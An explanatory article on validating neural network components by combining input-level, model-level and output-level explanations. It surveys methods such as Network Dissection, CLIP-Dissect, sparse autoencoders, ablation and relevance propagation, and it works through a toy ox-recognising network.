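# Validating Neural Network Components with Combined Input, Model and Output Explanations

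## Components, explanations and validation: the background

Component-level validation is a proposed way of checking neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models. As well as judging the network's answers, an examiner works out what each internal part does and compares this with what the network ought to be doing. A single way of explaining a part is often not enough, so some researchers combine several.

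The motive for validating components comes from engineering. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compare neural networks with aeroplanes. People build an aeroplane step by step, and they choose the function of a wing or a wheel before making it. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the paper, expands on the comparison in *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective on ten years of explanation research published by the Berlin institute BIFOLD. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each one to ensure that the whole is safe. By contrast, the designers of a neural network choose a layout and a training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network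 gives the right answers on example data, and nobody ever writes down what a given part is for.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note that large aircraft must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and that fatal accident rates come within a factor of ten to a hundred of it. They credit a long practice of specifying and understanding every step of a component for this record. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, testing is only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that errors are absent.

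The worry is greater with a trained network, because it can score well on a test whether it has learned a general rule or relies on a coincidence in the data. BIFOLD describes a well-known case in which certain image classifiers relied on a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in one collection. Without the tag, they no longer recognised the horse. When researchers pasted the tag into a picture of a car, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

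The aeroplane comparison works better as an aim than as a description. Unlike an aircraft part, a neuron has no specification, so the examiner has to discover its function first and then find a standard elsewhere to judge it against. A network also may not divide into parts with one function each.

### Layers, activations and components

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or numbers that stand for the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones. The simplest unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as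 ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is usually the prediction.

Activations change with every input, so recording them shows only how a network behaves on the inputs tested. Its weights are fixed after training and apply to all inputs, including untested ones.

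Image networks often use convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel, and researchers usually treat it as one unit. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for each token, and later layers read from the same list (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

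Single neurons are often awkward to explain because many of them are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues ask for two things before they use the word: strong activation for each of two distinct concepts, and evidence that changing the activation affects the network's behaviour on both. No single label fits such a neuron. Researchers have therefore looked for better units by rewriting a layer's activations, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train for the purpose. It takes the list z of a layer's activations and approximates it as a sum,

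z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, written as a fixed list of numbers the same length as z. Each x is the strength of that direction for the current input, and nearly all the x's are zero. The directions together form a dictionary, which normally has more entries than z has numbers. Each entry is an SAE feature, and its x is the feature's activation. The sum does not reproduce z exactly, and the remaining error is a part of the network's computation that no feature accounts for. In the landing system that Valentin and colleagues studied, z has 384 numbers for each of 256 patches of the camera image, and the dictionary has 512 entries. They found the dictionary with K-SVD, an older algorithm that solves the same kind of problem.

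Here, "component" means a neuron, a channel or an SAE feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" just as broadly, for anything that yields a single number for each input. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "legal citation". Barez and colleagues use "concept" more widely, for any reusable piece of information in a network, even one that people have no words for. The narrower sense suits validation because it is hard to write a requirement about something nobody can describe or point to.

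### Three questions about a component

An input-level explanation describes what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues define its goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from the input to the unit's activation. A good explanation therefore has to be right about both the inputs that activate the unit and those that don't. For example, the label "wheel" implies high activation on pictures with wheels and low activation on pictures without them.

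A model-level explanation describes how a component connects to the rest of the network by listing the earlier components that feed into it, the weights on those connections, and the later components that use its activation. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

Output-level explanations describe how a component affects the network's prediction. In ablation, an examiner sets the component's activation to zero or to a reference value and measures what changes. In steering, the examiner raises or fixes the activation and observes what the network then produces. It takes less computation to calculate a relevance score, which estimates how much the component contributed to one prediction.

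In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow neuroscientists' terms for two of these questions. A neuron's receptive field is what drives it, its projective field is what it does downstream, and explaining its part in the whole requires measuring both. They estimated the contributions of channels in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 pictures. ReLU keeps the activations in this network at zero or above, but the contributions were both positive and negative, so a strongly active channel can lower the score of the network's own answer. In every layer they examined, the contributions were also concentrated on fewer channels than the activations were, so much of what is active on a picture matters little to the answer. These results rest on a gradient-based estimate of each contribution,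 not on removing the channels one by one, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for activity and effect to be the same.

"Input-level explanation" has two meanings. Here, it means explaining one component across many inputs. In much of the literature on explainable AI, it means attributing a single prediction to pixels or words, often with a heatmap laid over the image. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature attribution and distinguishes it from attributing a prediction to training examples or to internal components. For the horse classifier, a heatmap can show that the tag influenced the prediction. But as Barez and colleagues point out about such methods in general, it does not show how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer, so an engineer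 who wanted to remove the tag detector would still not know where it was.

A combined framework records explanations at more than one level for each component and relates them to each other.

### Explaining is not yet validating

Validating a component means checking that it does what it should and nothing harmful, which requires somebody to state what it should do. An explanation such as "this component detects wheels" can be accurate without showing whether the component should be there. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of wheels, which are a valid concept for recognising a sports car but should be irrelevant to recognising an ox. In the classifier they examined with their method, SemanticLens, a wheel concept contributed to the "ox" class, along with other concepts related to ox-carts. The same component, with the same explanation, can therefore be valid for one class and not for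 another. A concept is spurious if it correlates with the right answer in the data but should not decide it.

Valentin and colleagues give a practical example of a stated requirement. Their network finds four reference points of a runway in a camera image. They required it to separate the runway's geometry from incidental appearance, such as haze or colour grading, and to rely mostly on the geometry. Their images came from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed a dictionary entry as content if it had the same pattern of activation across all four sources, and as style otherwise. They found that almost all of the weight in the network's final stage was on content.

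This result needed evidence about both inputs and connections. It is modest, and the paper presents it that way, because the requirement is only a necessary condition and a full account of such a network is still not possible. The sorting rule would also mistake a coincidence common to all four sources for content.

Any mistake in an explanation also carries over to the validation based on it. If a component labelled "wheel" in fact responds to any dark circle, a verdict that treats it as a wheel detector is about the wrong feature. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes. Coverage is the share of the network's components and behaviour that have a tested explanation.

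### A toy network that recognises oxen

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how the levels depend on each other. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, for whether a picture contains horns (H), a wheel (W) and a rare tag (T), like the one in the horse pictures. It has four components:

- h1 = ReLU(H)
- h2 = ReLU(W)
- h3 = ReLU(W)
- h4 = ReLU(W + T − 1)

The "ox" score is 3·h1 + h2 + 0·h3 − 5·h4, and a score above zero counts as "ox". The requirement is that horns determine the answer and that wheels and tags do not affect the score.

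| H | W | T | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | "Ox" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which an examiner observes the components. Suppose the tag never occurs in it, so the examiner sees only the four rows with T = 0.

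Judged by activations alone, h1 is a horn detector and h2 and h3 are both wheel detectors. The columns for h2 and h3 are identical and would stay identical however many pictures the examiner added, even though only one of the two components affects the answer.

Ablation distinguishes h2 from h3. Setting h2 to zero lowers the "ox" score by 1 whenever h2 was active, while setting h3 to zero changes nothing. But these effects alone don't show whether h2 responds to hooves, fur or wheels. A heatmap doesn't show this either. For a picture with horns and a wheel, it attributes 1 of the 4 points to the wheel, but doesn't show whether that point came through h2 or h3.

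Together, the two kinds of evidence show that h2 detects wheels and that the network uses it to recognise oxen, which violates the requirement. In the third row, a picture with a wheel but no horns therefore scores 1 and is classified as an ox. h3 also detects wheels but is harmless. The examiner can delete h2. Every picture in the probing dataset then scores 3 if it has horns and 0 if it does not, so on that evidence the network meets the requirement.

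It does not, because of h4. None of the examiner's pictures has the tag, and without it W + T − 1 is never above zero, so h4 is inactive on all of them. Ablating h4 changes nothing and any sensible relevance score for it is zero, so it looks like a dead unit. In the original network, though, a picture with horns and a wheel scores 4 without the tag and −1 with it, so the tag stops the network from recognising the ox. Deleting h2 lowers the score with the tag to −2, so the repair makes this case slightly worse.

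Steering can warn the examiner about h4, because forcing it to 1 lowers the score by 5. But the drop doesn't show what kind of picture would activate h4, or whether any would. Only the weights show this. h4 adds W and T and subtracts 1, so it needs both the wheel and the tag, and it enters the score with a weight of −5. The examiner can then make the missing picture, with both the wheel and the tag, and test it.

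The toy example is easier to interpret than a real image network in one respect, because its inputs are named. In a real network, the first weights apply to pixels, and later weights connect components identified only by number. To learn from a component's weights that it needs "wheel and tag", the examiner must already know which earlier components respond to wheels and which to tags.

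## Input level: what makes a component active

To find out which component responds to wheels, an examiner usually runs the network on many inputs and looks at the ones that activate each component most. This involves several choices, any of which can change the label a component gets.

The examiner starts by picking a probing dataset, which need not be the network's training data. The network processes every input while a program records the component's activation. A channel produces a grid of activations for each picture, so the program reduces the grid to one number, usually its mean or maximum. It then keeps the few inputs with the highest values, called the maximally activating examples. Next, it marks the part of each example that seems responsible for the activation. For pictures, it enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the picture, then highlights the area of high activation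 or crops the picture to it. For text, it brackets the tokens with the highest activations. Finally, a person or another program names what the marked parts have in common.

The examiner can also make examples instead of selecting them. In feature visualisation, a program starts from a random picture and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the component's activation. The result does not depend on what a dataset contains. In the toy network that recognises oxen, no picture in the probing dataset activated h4, so h4 has no top examples. A program that raised the sum inside h4, W + T − 1, would reach W = 1 and T = 1, the missing picture. It would have to raise the sum rather than h4 itself, because h4 stays at zero on all the known pictures, which leaves the program no direction to follow.

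In real networks, synthetic pictures are harder to interpret. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that these pictures are often abstract, capture few of the patterns that activate a neuron, and can differ between runs for the same neuron. They cite evidence that selected examples help users more. But selected examples include backgrounds, so if every top picture shows a plane in the sky, the examiner cannot tell whether the neuron responds to planes in general or only to planes in the sky.

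### Matching against labelled pictures

Naming thousands of channels by hand takes too long. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the step with a collection of pictures that has labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures, colours and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. The area above the threshold is the channel's mask, M, and the pixels with a given concept's label form a second mask, L. The intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the two masks agree:

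IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU is the number of positions in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over all the pictures. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label if its IoU is above 0.04.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an example with six positions and three concepts. With invented names for the concepts, it looks like this:

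| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "Wheel" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| "Metal" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| "Round" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

The masks for "wheel" and the channel overlap at positions 1 and 2 and together cover positions 1 to 4, so the IoU is 2/4. The channel gets the label "wheel", even though it is inactive on the wheel at position 4 and active at position 3, where there is no wheel.

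A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units reach it for any concept, even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues found to be the most interpretable of their networks. Scores are low partly because a difference in size between a channel's mask and a concept limits the IoU. If the mask covers 0.5% of the positions and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the channel is active only on that concept. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the channel picks out a small part of what the label covers.

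Human ratings are easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues showed people the most active patches for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages exclude channels for which people had not agreed on a description.

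A single word is often too crude a label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the six-position example, "wheel AND metal" covers only positions 1 and 2 and scores 2/3. The best label that uses each concept at most once is "(round AND NOT metal) OR wheel", which covers positions 1 to 4 and scores 3/4.

Finding the best label is difficult because a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. They used beam search, which keeps a few of the best short labels at each stage and extends only those. In the example, "round AND NOT metal" scores 1/3 by itself, behind "wheel AND metal" (2/3), "metal OR round" (3/5) and "wheel OR round" (1/2). A search that kept only the three best pairs would drop it and never find a label that scores 3/4. La Rosa and Gilpin devised an algorithm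 that always finds the best label, in time comparable to beam search. They used it to show that 10–40% of the earlier labels were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

"Best" means the highest IoU for a given dataset, list of concepts and maximum formula length. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas raise the IoU by themselves. In their tests on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the average IoU rose only from 0.05 for single concepts to 0.08 for combinations of three.

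The concept list is a more serious limit, since no search can find a concept that nobody labelled. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation model, a second network that marks where a named thing appears in a picture. The examiner can enter any list of concepts, check the resulting labels and add concepts that seem to be missing.

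They tried this on a bird species classifier, for which they had no pixel labels. With a general collection of labelled scenes, the older method gave parts of the classifier labels such as "pool table" and "car". With a suitable list of bird concepts, the new method's labels scored 4.3 out of 5 for relevance in a study with 100 participants, compared with 1.5 for the older method. However, the segmentation model's mistakes carry over into the labels. On scene pictures that also had human labels, the two versions agreed on only 56% of the labels for the highest activations. Some disagreements were slight, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the segmentation model also often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

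### Matching through an image-text model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) considers only how active a neuron is on each picture, not where in the picture it is active, and does not use masks. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers. Training gives a picture and its caption similar lists, so multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how well a text fits a picture.

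The method first computes this score for every probing picture and every candidate word. It then records the neuron's activation on each picture and chooses the word whose scores match the activations best. Oikarinen and Weng tried several measures of the match. The one that worked best builds on this formula:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of pictures that activate the neuron most, and p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that the word t fits all of them. The second term, p(t), is the average of the same probability over the top pictures of all neurons in the layer. Subtracting it penalises words that fit almost any set of pictures, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The final version uses the top 100 pictures and gives slightly more weight to those that activate the neuron more.

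CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled pictures. With 20,000 common English words as candidates, it described five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Oikarinen and Weng checked it on the last layer, where each neuron stands for a class and the right label is known. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, 95% of the labels were correct when the probing pictures came from ImageNet, the network's training set, and 46% were correct when they came from CIFAR-100.

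The last layer is also the easy case, because training ties each of its neurons to a named class. The team judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found 65.5% to be a good match. They acknowledge that the method has difficulty with simple local patterns because it ignores position, and that it may fail on subjects CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images.

### Descriptions written by language models

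A word list cannot express a pattern like "indefinite articles before certain nouns", so researchers studying language models switched to free-text descriptions. In 2023, a team used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, from the five text excerpts that activated the neuron most. Many later methods follow this approach.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions for each component. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts per component, spread over the top 1% of activations, and sorts them by meaning into five groups. A language model then reads the 20 most active excerpts in each group, with the active tokens in brackets, and writes one description per group. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that an earlier study had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM's descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal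 experiences, and indefinite articles. PRISM always makes five groups, so even a component with one meaning gets five descriptions, and the examiner has to judge how many meanings there are from how similar the descriptions are.

Newer methods treat a description as a hypothesis to test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, mentions programs that look for counterexamples and revise the wording, and AI agents that test descriptions. It classes a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is a selection of activating examples. The support is stronger if the description predicts activation on new inputs, including inputs that should leave the component inactive, and stronger still if it predicts correctly on near misses. By this standard, most labels from older methods are weakly supported until someone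 tests them with separate metrics.

### What the top examples leave out

A component's strongest activations account for only a small part of its effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time, measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 pictures, and calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the pictures that activated it most. On average, the top 15 pictures accounted for 0.26% of the effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. A top-15 picture has about nine times the effect of an average one, but there are very few of them.

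Looking only at the strongest activations can mislead because weaker ones often have a different cause. One neuron near the end of the network activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. An examiner who looked only at the 15 pictures that activate it most would call it a snow detector. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing such a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, with weights that best predict its activation over the whole range.

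La Rosa and colleagues instead split each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a label for each range. They inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across the full range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. A neuron is much more likely to be counted when the full range is used, since one unrelated label among the five is enough. La Rosa and colleagues also say that the judgements are subjective.

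They also found that the lowest activation range rarely means anything in a network with ReLU. In 93% of neurons, this range received a vague label such as "black OR blue OR grey", the same kind of label that untrained networks produce. The lowest activations can therefore seem meaningful when they are not, and most of the neglected information is in the middle ranges.

### A different dataset, a different label

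Even a clear pattern among the top examples can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model whose last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

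The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different pattern in each of three datasets. On Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Someone who examined only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

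To see how common this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know which sets were random sentences. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

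The result for random directions is the most troubling, because nobody would expect a random mixture to stand for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the collection. Annotators contributed to the illusion too, with one recording nearly three times as many patterns per set as another.

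The experiment covered only 25 neurons, and these were entries in a layer's output, not neurons inside a layer that each apply their own nonlinear function. The type of neuron may matter. When Bau and colleagues replaced the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, the number of concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, so the individual channels in that network matched more concepts than random mixtures did. BERT also had some stable meanings. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four collections. This share is small but far larger than chance would produce.

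Labels for neurons in image networks also change with the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using two sets of labelled pictures. About half of the neurons received very different labels from the two sets. One was labelled "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. The label from one set usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons do not respond to both concepts.

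Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing with pictures that resemble the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Using several datasets is safer for validation, because anything rare in the training data is also rare in a probing dataset that resembles it, and a component like h4 would again look dead.

### Several triggers, and what they leave open

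A well-known polysemantic neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAE features do not fully solve this problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* notes that many of them still have descriptions that cover several concepts.

Researchers now disagree about how common the problem is among neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata blames the old design and weak interpretability tools for much of the confusion, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is correct, some components that seemed to need several labels can be described by a single,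 better label.

Even an accurate label would not show how the network uses the component. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions to choose neurons that should matter for a concept, then changed their activations. On most tasks, this affected the model's behaviour about as much as changing randomly chosen neurons. Changing neurons for numerical expressions had more effect, but still far less than a simpler method, which chose neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens. Correlation is also input-level evidence, so the failure was partly due to poor descriptions. But the simpler method had to change large groups of neurons, often hundreds, and changing a single neuron did not alter the behaviour on any task tested.

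*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs suggest that it mixes unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

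## Output level: what a component does to the prediction

The plainest way to check whether the Llama neuron promotes "John" is to change its activation and see whether the name becomes less likely. In ablation, an examiner runs the network on an input x, notes the score f(x) for some answer, and runs it again with the activation of component j held at a reference value r:

effect of j = f(x) − f(x with aⱼ = r)

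A positive effect means that the component raised the score, and a negative effect means that it lowered it.

The result of an ablation depends on the reference value that replaces the component's activation. Zero is the usual choice, but some components are almost never at zero in normal use, so setting them to zero gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Ablation therefore measures the response to one particular and often abnormal change, which is why Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that it is not the same as removing the component.

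Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its actual value on another input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that suit this method: "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and the same sentence with Tokyo. The examiner saves the activation from the Tokyo prompt and inserts it into the Paris run. If the answer moves from "France" towards "Japan", the component carries information about the country. A component that only tracks grammar has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes little, whereas ablating it might make the output ungrammatical.

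Both methods need a separate run for every component and every input. ResNet-50 has 22,720 convolution filters (sets of weights that each produce one channel), so testing all of them on 50,000 pictures takes more than a billion runs.

### Estimating every effect at once

Calculus offers a shortcut. For a small change in aⱼ, the output changes by roughly the size of the change times the slope, ∂f/∂aⱼ. Setting aⱼ to zero is a change of −aⱼ, which gives the first-order estimate

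relevance of j ≈ aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

One backward pass computes the slopes for all components, so the examiner needs two passes per input, one forward and one backward, however many components there are. The same estimate is called attribution patching when it uses a value from another input instead of zero.

In the toy network that recognises oxen, the estimate is exact because the score is a weighted sum of the four components. For a picture with horns, a wheel and the tag, the estimates are 3 for h1, 1 for h2, 0 for h3 and −5 for h4, which add up to the score of −1.

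Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope at a single point can give a misleading estimate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, although setting x to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight path from the reference value to the actual one. In this example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average of 1/2 times the change of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The method requires 20 to 300 evaluations of the network instead of one. They designed it for pixels and words, but the same calculation works for components.

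### Relevance propagation

Another family of methods hands the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its score. Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its sum:

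R(i←k) = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k, and the sum runs over all of k's inputs. A unit's relevance is the total of the shares it receives from the units it feeds.

Suppose unit k has a relevance of 8 and two inputs, which contribute 6 and −2 to a sum of 4. The first input receives 8 · 6/4 = 12 and the second 8 · (−2)/4 = −4. These shares add up to 8, so the total relevance is unchanged. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. The equality is exact only without biases, since a bias absorbs part of the relevance.

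The formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second input contributes −5.9 instead of −2, the shares are 480 and −472. Practical versions therefore change the formula, for instance by giving positive contributions more weight.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides it in proportion to absolute size. In the example with 6 and −2, that rule gives 6 and 2, which also add up to 8, but the second input now appears to support the unit it actually inhibited. They present relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so two examiners can both follow the method and get different scores.

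The basic rule is also closely related to the first-order estimate, because in a ReLU network without biases it gives exactly activation times gradient. To show this, we write each relevance as an activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. The activation of an active unit equals the weighted sum of its inputs, so the two cancel in the formula, and the factor for input i becomes Σₖ wᵢₖcₖ, which is the chain rule for derivatives. Any advantage over activation times gradient therefore has to come from the modified rules.

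Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This objection is serious for pixels but matters less for components, because components are themselves details of how a network computes its function.

### Following one component

Ordinary relevance propagation combines the contributions of all channels into one heatmap. For a picture of a dog, it may highlight the head without showing whether the fur or the eyes mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) separates these contributions. During the backward pass, the method sets the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer to zero, except for the channels of interest, and then continues as usual. With only the "fur" channel left, the heatmap shows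 where fur contributed to "dog", and the sum of the heatmap shows how much. One such map takes about as much computation as a backward pass.

Achtibat and colleagues also use these scores to choose example pictures for a component, selecting those on which it is most relevant to a prediction instead of those on which it is most active. In the image classifier VGG-16, they examined filters that respond to a watermark on a picture of a safe. The most activating examples suggested that the filters respond to white strokes in general, but the most relevant examples showed that the network mainly used them for white strokes in written characters.

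One of these filters was also spuriously relevant to "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", because many training pictures for these classes carried similar watermarks. But like the wheel concept, it is legitimate for other classes. It helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would make the model worse at recognising them.

Relevance can also distinguish components that an examiner might merge because their activations are similar. Four filters in another layer of the network all responded to buttons and keys. Two that responded to round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one that responded to keyboard layouts did the opposite.

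To test whether people can use such explanations, Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. They asked groups of 25 online participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept relevance and example pictures, participants recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. With integrated gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, about as good as guessing. Participants nevertheless rated the more useful explanations as the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident.

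### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Language models complicate the backward pass because their layers multiply activations by one another. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, use one set of activations to scale another. The gated neurons in most recent models do the same.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once and stores its activations. It then takes the direction that raises a chosen token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and carries it backwards through the layers. At each layer it holds the stored activations fixed, which makes the step approximately linear. Where two quantities multiply, the method by default gives half the weight to the content and half to the parts that control its passage. To score a component, it multiplies the component's stored contribution by the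 direction at that point, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by ranking all its attention heads and neurons, keeping only the highest-ranked ones and gradually restoring the others. They measured how much of the right token's probability remained, averaged over the whole process, with the intact model set at 100. On factual completions such as naming a place, their ranking reached 123.5, attribution patching 81.4 and a random ranking 27.6. Values can exceed 100 because some of the omitted components lower the right token's probability.

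On a second task, the model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The new method scored 86.9, slightly above attribution patching at 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activation scored 93.1, so the new method is not always the most accurate low-compute option.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared it with activation patching for 1,024 attention heads on the name task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rankings agreed much less over all heads (0.39), which they attribute to about 900 heads that have almost no effect and whose order is mostly noise. This is good enough for finding the few important heads, but a low rank would be weak evidence that a particular head is harmless.

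The method saves more time over activation patching as the text gets longer. On short factual prompts, it took 5.0 seconds and activation patching took 14.9. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, it took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. Attribution patching also needs just one backward pass, so the method has a speed advantage only over exact patching.

Because the method explains logits, it assigns no contribution to a component that makes an answer more likely by lowering the logits of competing answers. The linear steps also discard interactions between components, which are a problem for exact ablation too.

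### Why removing one component can mislead

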